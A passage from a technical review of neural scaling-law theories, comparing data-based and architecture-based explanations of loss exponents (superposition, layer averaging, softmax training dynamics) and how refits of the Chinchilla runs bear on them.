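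Dębowski's derivation does not require correlations between tokens to fade as a power law. Its main example, the Santa Fe process, produces labelled items that arrive independently with Zipf frequencies, the kind of data that Hutter's memorising learner faces. Within one such text, no token is correlated with any other, so there is no horizon for more data to extend, yet the loss still falls as a power law.

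The two accounts are compatible for the texts that Cagnetta and colleagues measured. In their notation, Dębowski's limit is $\alpha_D \le \gamma$, and $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is below $\gamma$ whenever $\beta > 1/2$. Their predictions would differ for a dataset whose sentences had all been shuffled into random order, which leaves word frequencies unchanged but removes nearly all correlations beyond a sentence. The loss should level off once the model can use a full sentence if longer horizons drive the improvement, but keep falling if rare items drive it.

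## The view that architecture and loss function fix the exponents

The theories so far trace the exponents to the training data: its dimension, how often it requires each skill, or how quickly its correlations fade. In a series of papers from 2025 and 2026, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu, Jeff Gore and their co-authors trace them to the model instead. They attribute the reducible loss to three bottlenecks: layers of limited width must represent too many features, a limited number of layers must turn those features into a prediction, and limited training must push the predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. They argue that each bottleneck produces a power law with a fixed exponent, and that the data mostly affect the coefficients.

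### More features than dimensions

A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and it probably uses many more concepts than that, but its layers are at most a few thousand dimensions wide. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. The model can either represent only $m$ features or represent more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

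Liu and colleagues compared these options in a small network adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. Feature $k$ is active with probability $p_k$, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2. The network compresses the list $x$ into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

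Row $k$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $k$, and the loss is the squared difference between $y$ and $x$.

Adjusting weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, changed the degree of superposition without changing the data. With enough weight decay, the rows for rare features shrank to almost nothing, and the network represented roughly the $m$ most frequent features. Negative weight decay pushed every row towards a length of 1, and the network represented nearly all the features. Most rows had a length close to 0 or 1, so counting the rows longer than one half gave the number of represented features.

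Suppose $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-s}$. (This $s$ is $1+\alpha$ in the notation used above for skills, but Liu and colleagues call it $\alpha$.) When superposition is weak and $s > 1$, the tail sum over the ignored features gives a width exponent of $s - 1$, and the measured exponents were close to this. When the frequencies were an exponential or linear function of $k$, the loss did not follow a power law either.

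Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for all three kinds of frequency distribution. It was also lower than under weak superposition at the same width. Increasing the average number of active features raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

### Why overlap gives 1/width

If feature $j$ is active and its direction overlaps with that of feature $i$, some of its signal leaks into the output for $i$. The leak is proportional to the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$, so it increases the squared error in proportion to $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. The loss therefore depends on how small the squared overlaps can be.

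Take $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions and write all their dot products in a $\nu \times \nu$ matrix. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $\nu$. At most $m$ eigenvalues differ from zero, because the vectors have only $m$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal $\nu/m$, and this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. This gives

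$$\sum_{i,j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

Subtracting the $\nu$ diagonal entries and dividing by the $\nu(\nu-1)$ others gives

$$\text{average squared overlap} \ge \frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu-1)} \approx \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{when } \nu \gg m$$

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least 0.00098, and doubling the width roughly halves this lower bound. The formula does not include feature frequencies, so the exponent can be the same for very different data. The bound reaches zero when $m = \nu$, so the power law should end as the width approaches the number of features worth representing.

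This is only a lower bound, and a trained network could do worse. In the experiments, the most frequent features had average squared overlaps close to the bound. There were about $m^2/2$ of these features, which is close to the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally in $m$ dimensions. Rarer features overlapped more. If their overlaps do not shrink with width, their contribution to the loss is proportional to the total frequency beyond rank $m^2/2$, which falls as $m^{-2(s-1)}$. The measured width exponent followed the rule

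$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\ 2(s-1)\}$$

The exponent therefore depends on the data again once $s$ exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues found this rule by measurement but could not derive the switch. Adding the two contributions would not produce it, because the slower power law dominates the sum at large widths. They suggest that when frequencies fall steeply, training concentrates on reducing errors for the most common features.

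### The test on open language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and analysed the output matrix, which has one row per token. The rows overlapped, and their mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They also measured the models' losses on several collections of text and fitted

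$$L = \frac{C_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

with one coefficient and one exponent for all the models, and a constant $L_{\text{other}}$ that varied with the model family and the text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they converted the parameter exponent into a width exponent and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

The measured overlaps are weak evidence, because vectors in random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. The loss exponent is stronger evidence. Token frequencies fall with an $s$ of about 1, for which weak superposition predicts a width exponent near zero. A model that represented only the most common tokens would therefore gain much less from extra width than these models did. But this argument depends on treating tokens as the features, and the frequencies of more abstract features could fall differently.

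Both exponents are also about two standard errors below 1. Wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fits don't isolate the effect of width. In the Chinchilla models, parameters grow as $m^{2.52}$, which implies that depth grows as about $m^{0.52}$. If two thirds of the size-limited loss falls as 1/width and one third as 1/depth, the combined slope against width is $2/3 + 0.52/3$, or 0.84, which is close to the measured 0.88. The data are compatible with a separate contribution from depth, but they can't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced overlap.

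The small-network experiments also don't explain why language models have strong superposition. Developers usually train language models with positive weight decay, which reduced superposition in the experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that softmax and cross-entropy might encourage superposition, or that it forms more easily because $m^2/2$ exceeds the vocabulary size in language models.

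### Averaging over similar layers

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the vector that represents a token. In their work on depth, Liu and colleagues consider three ways a network might use its layers. Each layer could build more abstract features from the previous layer's, the layers could move the vector along a smooth path in small steps, or many layers could each add a noisy version of the same correction.

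For the third possibility, suppose that each of $\ell$ layers contributes $1/\ell$ of its own estimate and makes an error $e_i$. The errors have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected square of their average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} e_i\right)^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{\ell}\right)$$

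The loss is roughly quadratic for small errors, so independent errors ($\rho = 0$) give the 1/depth law described earlier. Adding layers does not remove errors that the layers share.

Along a smooth path, by contrast, each step has length $1/\ell$ and an error proportional to $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, their sum scales as $\sqrt{\ell} \times \ell^{-2} = \ell^{-3/2}$, and the loss falls as $\ell^{-3}$.

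Liu and colleagues studied how real models use their layers by measuring how far each layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model rotated each token's vector. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers each rotated it by a similar, small amount. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The others, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the average rotation in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. If each layer handled its own level of abstraction, we would instead expect a deeper model to keep the shallower model's steps and add new ones.

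These averages don't rule out the possibility that different groups of layers do different things. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, one group retrieved information about the Space Needle, and a later group used it to predict "Seattle". Averaging might happen within each group.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, investigates why layers behave alike. It focuses on attention, the operation that lets a token collect information from other tokens. Standard attention uses a softmax, so a token can put nearly all its weight on a few others. Linear attention omits the softmax and can't select as sharply.

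Small models were trained to find the two examples in a context most similar to a query and average their labels. With linear attention, adding layers beyond the first one or two did not reduce the loss. With softmax attention, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank as 1/depth for every data spectrum tested. On an easier task, copying the label of the single best match, linear attention produced a power law whose exponent depended on the spectrum, while softmax attention solved the task with one layer.

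This directly demonstrates that architecture can determine whether the data's spectrum affects an exponent. But the softmax model's design favours averaging, because every layer reads the same unchanged context and the output is the average of the layers' separate predictions. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed signs of the same scaling, but Peng and colleagues have no full theory for them. They also caution that the mechanism may not be the main one in language models.

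### Why softmax slows training down

The softmax gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{y}$, where $y$ is the token's score. To assign a probability close to 1, a model has to raise one score far above the others. In their work on training time, Liu and colleagues model this step with a one-layer student that learns to match a one-layer teacher's probabilities. They assume that the student's scores are proportional to the teacher's and that only their overall scale, $\beta$, still has to grow.

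Consider a context in which the two best tokens have scores that differ by $g$ before scaling. The student gives the second token a probability of about $e^{-\beta g}$ relative to the first, so the loss is negligible unless $g$ is smaller than about $1/\beta$. In a large and varied dataset, some contexts are nearly tied. "My favourite pet is a", for example, might continue with "dog" or "cat". If gaps close to zero are neither absent nor unusually common, the share of contexts with a gap below $1/\beta$ is proportional to $1/\beta$. Each of them adds a similar amount to the loss, so

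$$L - E \propto \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad -\frac{dL}{d\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}$$

Gradient descent increases $\beta$ at a rate proportional to this slope:

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \beta^{-2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - E \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. As the scores grow, fewer contexts still produce a useful gradient, and halving the loss takes eight times as much training.

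The derivation applies only when the teacher's probabilities are sharply peaked and the student's scores are large but still much smaller than the teacher's. If the teacher's probabilities are fairly even, or if the student's scores are close to the teacher's, the loss falls exponentially instead. To check whether next-token probabilities in language are peaked enough, Liu and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' irreducible loss of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. Independent, normally distributed scores would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to produce entropy that low, which is above the estimated threshold of 4.55 for the peaked regime. This check is rough because real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed.

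A more serious gap is that the scores in Pythia models eventually stop growing while the loss keeps falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights. Their small model behaved the same way when they added weight decay, and its loss still fell as $\tau^{-1/3}$, but the derivation doesn't cover this case.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, extended this work by deriving the same exponent without assuming that the student is already aligned with the teacher. Their student learns from examples that each have one correct label. Late in training, only examples close to the boundary between two classes still affect the weights, and the band of such examples narrows as the weights grow. With a fixed learning rate, both the loss and the error rate fall as $\tau^{-1/3}$.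 In simulations, correlated inputs delayed this behaviour, but the eventual slope was still consistent with the theory.

Kühn and colleagues also found a case in which the data still determine the exponent. They considered many subtasks with frequencies proportional to $k^{-s}$ and gave each subtask its own set of weights. The total error then falls with an exponent of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{3},\ 1 - \frac{1}{s}\right\}$$

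If $s = 1+\alpha$, the second term is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, the data exponent in the theory of discrete skills. If $s = 1.34$, the overall exponent is 0.25, even though the error on each subtask eventually falls with an exponent of one third. The softmax sets the overall exponent only if $s$ is at least 1.5.

This substantially qualifies the claim that exponents don't depend on the data. The qualification might not apply to a model that can represent only the most frequent subtasks, because such a model approaches its own floor as $\tau^{-1/3}$. Kühn and colleagues suggest that Pythia models, which train for a long time at a fixed size, may be models of this kind.

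### Superposition and training speed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that superposition can also change the time exponent. Their student learns to multiply each of 1,024 features by its own constant. Feature $k$ appears with frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, and its constant is $k^{-b}$. A student with a dimension for every feature learns the features one after another, most frequent first, and its loss falls with an exponent of $(a+2b-1)/a$. When the student had to fit the features into fewer dimensions, the exponent was about 1 for every $a$ and $b$ they tried. For $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, that was an increase from 0.09.

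Chen and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between directions, which mixes the features so that the student learns them all in parallel. They did not derive the value 1. They obtained it from a fit to the middle part of training, and found it only when the output layer had a ReLU and a bias.

This model's exponent of 1 for training time need not contradict the one-third law, because the model minimises squared error and has no softmax. If both processes limited a language model's training, the slower one-third law would eventually dominate. The result supports the idea that superposition can make an exponent insensitive to the data's frequency distribution, but it also shows that such an exponent need not match the value seen in language models.

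### Combining the three laws

Liu and Gore add the three contributions to the irreducible loss:

$$L = E + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

A transformer has about $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters. Substituting $\ell = N/(12m^2)$ and minimising the two size terms gives

$$\frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

The best width and depth therefore both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and the loss due to limited model size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. At this optimum, limited width contributes twice as much loss as limited depth.

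In a single pass over the data, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule for every model, $\tau$ is proportional to $D$. The last term then falls as $D^{-1/3}$. For a fixed compute budget $C = 6ND$, the loss is lowest when the size term and the data term are equal. Parameters and tokens then both grow as $C^{1/2}$, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and

$$L - E \propto C^{-1/6}$$

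Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss to 68 per cent of its starting value, and halving it takes 64 times the compute.

Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, doesn't derive the sum. He describes the formula as semi-empirical and justifies adding the terms by heuristic arguments and by analogy with the Chinchilla formula. Imperfect representations could make the later layers or the training process less effective, which would add terms that depend on two of the variables at once. Liu expects such terms to shrink faster than the main ones as models grow. The formula fits the Chinchilla losses well, but a good fit over a limited range doesn't show that the missing terms are small everywhere.

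The group's own depth experiments contain an interaction of this kind. During training, the smooth-path exponent rose towards 3 most slowly when the target probabilities were sharply peaked. Language has peaked targets, so a language model that follows a smooth path could also show a loss proportional to 1/depth if it has not finished training. The main evidence against this explanation is still that successive layers make nearly unrelated changes.

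The theory also predicts loss from width and depth, not from parameter count. Increasing only the width makes the width term fall as $N^{-1/2}$ but leaves the depth term unchanged, while adding only layers makes the depth term fall as $N^{-1}$ and leaves the width term unchanged. An exponent of one third for parameters appears only when width and depth grow together. With coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla models, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5 per cent, so the theory is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model's shape has little effect. Its distinctive prediction is that for models far outside that range, adding parameters in only one direction should soon stop helping.

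Liu and Gore hypothesize that the exponents are fixed within one class of models, and a sufficiently different architecture could belong to another class. Liu estimates that if each layer did a different job, loss might fall exponentially with depth, which would raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5. If a new output layer also removed the softmax bottleneck, the exponent could reach 1/2, and halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the compute instead of 64 times.

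## The relation between the parameter exponent and the data exponent

Most of the theories predict how the parameter exponent and the data exponent are related, so measuring both in one set of training runs could in principle distinguish between them. In the smooth-function theory of Bahri and colleagues, the exponents are equal because parameters and examples divide up the same data manifold. The theory of discrete skills predicts a smaller data exponent, $\alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$, where $\alpha_N$ is the parameter exponent. The architectural theory predicts that both are one third, and the horizon theory predicts only the data exponent.

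The data exponents predicted by equality and by the skills relation differ by $\alpha_N^2/(1+\alpha_N)$. This difference is 0.5 when $\alpha_N$ is 1, 0.086 when it is 0.34, and 0.009 when it is 0.1. The test therefore needs either large exponents or very precise measurements of them.

### How far fitted exponents can be trusted

Michaud and colleagues fitted the first six Pythia models with no irreducible loss and got a parameter exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh model because it did not follow the trend. When Barkeshli and colleagues added an irreducible loss, the exponent nearly doubled, to 0.16. Leaving out the irreducible loss also makes the theories harder to tell apart. The data exponent predicted by the skills relation differs from the one predicted by equal exponents by only 0.006 when the parameter exponent is 0.083, and by 0.022 when it is 0.16.

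Michaud and colleagues also measured how the loss of individual Pythia models fell during training, and found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. These are below the 0.077 that their relation gives for $\alpha_N = 0.083$. But the loss of a fixed-size model eventually levels off, which lowers the measured exponent, so the low values are weak evidence for any relation.

Fitted values also depend on the range of model or dataset sizes included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues found that nearly all of theirs shifted when they changed this range, even with the Chinchilla runs. Their confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, because they took each interval from repeated fits over the same range, with the signs of the residuals randomly flipped. The published error on an exponent can therefore be much smaller than the change from dropping a few points at one end.

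A third problem is what to count as a parameter. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048 on web text. At these sizes, most parameters are in the embedding table. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the total count grows roughly 60-fold over these widths, while the count without embeddings grows about 1,000-fold. The same fall in loss is therefore spread over a much wider range of $N$ when embeddings are excluded.

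Whether embedding parameters are counted changes the recommended split of compute between model size and data. With embeddings included, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Without them, the best model size grew as $C^{0.74}$, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. This choice therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two recommendations.

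Each point on a scaling curve is supposed to be the lowest loss a model of that size can reach, but researchers can try only a limited number of learning rates and other settings. If poor settings hurt small models more than large ones, better tuning will lower the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every size might even remove the power law in $N$, since small models can often represent better solutions than training finds.

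### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

*Chinchilla Scaling* repeated the fit on 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. The parameter exponent rose only from 0.34 to about 0.35, but the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, and the coefficient $B$ of the data term from 411 to 2,085 (standard error 1,293). Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same runs and got almost the same values.

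The main reason for the difference is that Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding then made the published formula worse. *Chinchilla Scaling* found more precise values, including a data exponent of 0.2849, in comments left in the original paper's source file. Rounding this exponent to 0.28 raises the predicted loss by 0.07 nats at 10 billion tokens and by 0.04 at 100 billion. The refitted formula is typically off by only about 0.02 nats.

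Over much of the measured range, the two formulas are hard to tell apart. For a model of unlimited size, the original formula (with the unrounded exponents) gives a loss of 2.275 at 10 billion tokens and 1.995 at 100 billion, while the refit gives 2.273 and 2.013. The gap grows to 0.05 nats at a trillion tokens. The formulas differ mainly in how they divide the loss between the floor and the part that depends on data. The refit has a higher floor, so its data-dependent part has to fall faster.

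Other choices move the data exponent further, even though the runs are the same:

| Analysis of the Chinchilla runs | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, separate fit for each model size | Too few runs | 0.41 on average, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Liu, separate terms for width and depth | About 1/3, if width and depth grow together | 0.30 |

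Liu used only the 200 or so runs with the lowest losses, reasoning that the theory should be accurate only for large, well-trained models. This is reasonable, but it selects runs by the quantity that the formula has to predict. It also changes the range of the fit, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that exponents are sensitive to that range.

### Which theories the measurements favour

For $\alpha_N = 0.34$, the skills relation predicts a data exponent of 0.25, the smooth-function theory 0.34 and the architectural theory 0.33. The original value of 0.285 falls between the first prediction and the other two. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that it was slightly closer to their own prediction than to equality between the parameter and data exponents.

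The refit removes that support, because with a parameter exponent of 0.348 the skills relation predicts a data exponent of 0.26, and the measured value is 0.37. The reported uncertainty in $B$ corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.03 in the data exponent, so the gap of 0.11 is about four standard errors. The two measured exponents differ by only 0.02, which is within the error.

The compute recipe provides a partly independent check. If the best model size grows with compute as $C^a$, then $a = \alpha_D/(\alpha_N+\alpha_D)$. This holds for all three joint formulas discussed at the end of this section, so it does not depend on how the two limits combine. Equal exponents give $a = 0.5$, while the skills relation gives $1/(2+\alpha_N)$, or 0.43. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 and 0.49 from the two methods that did not use a formula. Barkeshli and colleagues used a small neural network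 to interpolate between the Chinchilla losses and got 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens. These results all favour nearly equal exponents, and they agree better with the refit than with the original formula, which gives 0.46.

Liu's value of 0.30 ± 0.01 does not clearly favour either side, since it is three standard errors below one third and five above 0.25. Liu's explanation for the gap from one third is that the prediction applies to training time $\tau$, which is only roughly proportional to $D$ because different models may use different maximum learning rates. For Pythia, where $\tau$ is known, Liu fitted the loss against $\tau$, and the training parts of the loss from different models fell on one curve, with exponents close to one third. The Pythia result is better evidence for the architectural theory than the Chinchilla fit, but it does not test the parameter exponent.

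### Why equal exponents do not identify a theory

The refit can't distinguish between the theories that predict equal exponents. The architectural theory predicts one third, and both refitted values are within about 1.5 standard errors of that. The smooth-function theory allows any common value. In that theory, an exponent of 0.35 corresponds to about 11.4 dimensions, but the loss curves don't provide a separate measurement of the dimension.

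The smooth-function theory doesn't exactly predict equal exponents in these runs, either. Bahri and colleagues derive equality for models that have fully fitted their training data, whereas the Chinchilla models saw most of their text once. For training time, the fixed-kernel model described earlier gives an exponent of about 0.26 when $\alpha_N$ is 0.35, and the version that learns its features gives 0.41. The refitted data exponent of 0.37 is much closer to 0.41. The same measurement could therefore support equality between the parameter and data exponents, a universal one-third law, or feature learning in a model whose time exponent happens to be close to its parameter exponent.

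The theory of discrete skills can also produce equal exponents. One way, described earlier, is for rarer skills to take up more parameters. Another involves the speed of learning.

### If skills are learned at a steady rate

The skills relation for single-pass training assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used, so the $n$-th skill takes a time proportional to $n^{1+\alpha}$. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes instead that networks learn skills one after another. If each skill takes about the same time, the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps $S$. The loss then falls as $S^{-\alpha}$, and the exponents for parameters and training time are equal.

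The change needed is smaller than it sounds. Suppose that the time to learn a skill with use frequency $p$ is proportional to $p^{-z}$. Then

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{z\,(1+\alpha_N)}$$

The original theory has $z = 1$. For $\alpha_N = 0.34$, the parameter and data exponents are equal when $z = 0.75$. Michaud and colleagues measured $z = 0.81$ in their artificial parity task, which would give a data exponent of 0.31 for the same $\alpha_N$. Values of $z$ between 0.7 and 0.9 would cover both the original Chinchilla exponents and the refit.

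In the parity task, the exponent for training steps was 0.45, higher than the 0.4 that the theory predicts for parameters. This contradicts the skills relation, in which the exponent for training steps is smaller than the exponent for parameters.

This fix makes $z$ a free parameter unless someone measures it on language. It also applies only when the number of training steps limits learning. If a network needs a minimum number of different examples to learn each skill, and the dataset is small enough that the network has time to learn everything it can from it, the original relation should still hold. The Chinchilla runs can't test this, because steps and unique tokens varied together.

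### Exponent pairs from other experiments

Michaud and colleagues plotted parameter and data exponents that Pablo Villalobos had compiled from many earlier studies. Most of the points from Rosenfeld and colleagues' study had a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the skills relation predicts. But the plotted points were widely scattered, and some of the studies may have measured an exponent for training steps instead of dataset size. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were "too messy" to settle whether the relation holds.

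Later measurements have not made the picture much tidier. The last column of this table gives the data exponent that the skills relation predicts from the measured parameter exponent:

| Models | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Skills prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no irreducible loss | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.348 | 0.37 | 0.258 |
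| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, standard setup | 0.354 | 0.511 | 0.261 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, μP | 0.501 | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, four layers, μP | 0.506 | 0.362 | 0.336 |

μP, or maximal update parameterization, is a way of setting initial weights and learning rates so that features change by a similar amount in networks of different widths. The last three rows all come from transformers trained on the same web text. In the standard setup the data exponent is well above the parameter exponent, which none of the relations predicts. With μP it is below, and the four-layer result agrees with the skills relation. The exponents in the μP rows vary by about 0.09 to 0.15 between fits at different model and dataset sizes, so the agreement is loose.

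The reversal may not be due to μP, because the setups also differed in context length and batch size. The standard runs used contexts of 100 tokens and batches of 512 sequences, while the μP runs used contexts of 50 tokens and batches of 100 sequences. Whatever the cause, training details that none of the theories of data structure include changed which exponent was larger. A theory that derives the exponents from the text alone can be right only if at least one of these setups was badly trained.

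The two-layer runs also fit the architectural theory poorly. Depth was fixed, so the theory predicts that the part of the loss that depends on size should fall as 1/width. Because the embedding table contains so many of the parameters, an exponent of 0.354 in the total parameter count corresponds to only about 0.4 to 0.5 in width, and the μP result corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Both are below the predicted exponent of 1. These models are tiny, and the theory is supposed to hold best for large ones, but its usual agreement with one third depends on width and depth growing together, which did not happen in these runs.

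Even the best split of compute between model size and tokens depended on the method used to estimate it in the standard two-layer runs. A Chinchilla-style fit gave a parameter exponent of 0.365 and a data exponent of 0.503, which imply that the best model size grows as $C^{0.58}$ and the number of tokens as $C^{0.42}$. The neural-network interpolation instead had them growing at almost the same rate. One of the two methods must be wrong about these runs, more likely the Chinchilla formula, because it fitted the losses much worse.

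### Why one theory predicts 0.14 to 0.19 and another one third

The predictions for the data exponent differ by about a factor of two. The horizon theory in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, and the trained models roughly matched both values. The architectural theory predicts one third for any text whose next-token probabilities are sharply peaked.

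Some of this could be due to the irreducible loss, which Cagnetta and colleagues left out of their fits. A true exponent of one third would look like 0.185 if the irreducible loss made up 44 per cent of the total loss, and like 0.141 if it made up 58 per cent. Shares of that size are plausible, because in the original Chinchilla fit the irreducible loss is already 69 per cent of the total for a 100-million-parameter model with unlimited data.

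A floor that large should also bend the curve. If the slope is 0.141 in the middle of a tenfold range of data, it should fall from about 0.17 at the start of the range to 0.11 at the end. The TinyStories curve does flatten, although the limited context window could also be the cause. The WikiText curve shows no sign of flattening, since the fit to five points gave slopes of 0.132 to 0.155 and the fit to all eight gave 0.147 to 0.161. The missing floor is therefore a less convincing explanation for WikiText.

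The choice of corpus could matter, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained on a much broader mix of text. If correlations decay as they do in the two small datasets ($\beta$ of about 0.9), the horizon theory needs an entropy exponent $\gamma$ of 0.6 to produce a data exponent of one third. The estimates discussed earlier range from 0.18 to 0.44, and the floor does not affect the method that gave the highest one. With $\gamma$ at 0.44, correlations in a broad corpus would have to decay more slowly, with $\beta$ of about 0.66, to produce the same data exponent. Nobody has reported both exponents for a corpus like Chinchilla's.

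The experiments also differed in what limited their models. The amount of unique text limited Cagnetta and colleagues' models, whereas in the Chinchilla runs each extra token also meant more training. An exponent of one third for training steps and a smaller one for unique text could therefore both be right.

But both limits should then appear in large single-pass runs, which have finite text and a finite number of steps. If their contributions add, the one with the smaller exponent eventually dominates, so the data exponent should fall towards 0.14 to 0.19 as datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues used far more text than Cagnetta and colleagues, yet every analysis of the Hoffmann runs gives a higher exponent. Either the contribution from the horizon is small at that scale, or its exponent is larger for their text, or the fitted floor has absorbed part of it. The last possibility is hard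 to exclude because a slowly falling term looks much like a constant over a limited range.

### Formulas for limited parameters and limited data

All of these comparisons depend on how the two limits combine when neither $N$ nor $D$ is very large. Three proposals fit into one expression:

$$L - E = \left[\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}\right)^{r} + \left(\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}\right)^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

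With $r = 1$, this is the Chinchilla sum. As $r$ grows without limit, it becomes the larger of the two penalties. With $r = 1/\alpha_D$, it becomes the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used, except that they left out $E$:

$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_0}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

If each penalty is 0.1 nats on its own and $\alpha_D$ is one third, the reducible loss is 0.2 nats under the sum, 0.126 nats under Kaplan's formula and 0.1 nats under the maximum. The differences are largest when the penalties are equal, which is what developers aim for when they train models.

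The maximum follows from the simplest version of the skills theory. Parameters and data each limit how many skills a network can learn, and the tighter limit determines the loss. The architectural theory leads to the sum because it treats width, depth and training time as separate sources of error. The horizon theory has no parameter exponent, so it makes no prediction here.

Kaplan's formula is broadly consistent with the smooth-function theory. Bahri and colleagues predict that a small model's loss approaches its plateau as $1/D$ when data become plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues chose their formula to have this property, which the additive formula lacks because its data term always falls as $D^{-\alpha_D}$. Maloney and colleagues' solvable model gives Kaplan's formula with equal exponents, apart from a correction for the finite number of patterns in the data. However, the formula only partly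 matches the theory for deep networks, because with equal exponents it approaches the plateau set by a small dataset as $1/N$, which Bahri and colleagues expect only of linear models.

### How well the joint formulas fit

The sum fits the Chinchilla runs to within about 0.02 nats, but its errors follow a pattern. When Barkeshli and colleagues held out a fifth of the runs and predicted their losses, neural-network and kernel interpolation had nearly half the squared error of the sum. On some of their own runs, the sum did 30 to 40 times worse than these methods. Fitting a separate power law in $D$ for each model size cut the squared error on the Chinchilla runs to a sixth. Some improvement was inevitable with so many more free parameters, but the fitted data exponents varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, and under the sum they should all be the same. Under Kaplan's formula, a fit at fixed $N$ should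 give exponents closer to 1 for small models with plentiful data, and lower ones for large models with little data. An easy test would be to check whether the high exponents belong to the small models.

*Skaling* (2026) compared the sum with a law that combines separate Chinchilla exponents with Kaplan's way of coupling the two limits. On a collection of training runs called Farseer, the sum explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss and the coupled law explained 99.8 per cent. The coupled law had about a third of the sum's error when predicting loss for larger models, and less than half when predicting loss for larger datasets. The two laws had similar errors for the most distant predictions.

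The gap between the additive and coupled laws was much wider when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model and dataset sizes. The additive law's explained variation fell to 95.4 per cent, while the coupled law still explained 99.5 per cent and had about a sixth of the additive law's error on the most distant predictions. This tests the coupling harder because a formula fitted along two edges of the grid must predict the effect of changing both quantities together. The result suggests that limited size and limited data interact in a way that adding two penalties doesn't capture correctly. It favours the form derived from the smooth-function models, but other mechanisms could produce a similar interaction.

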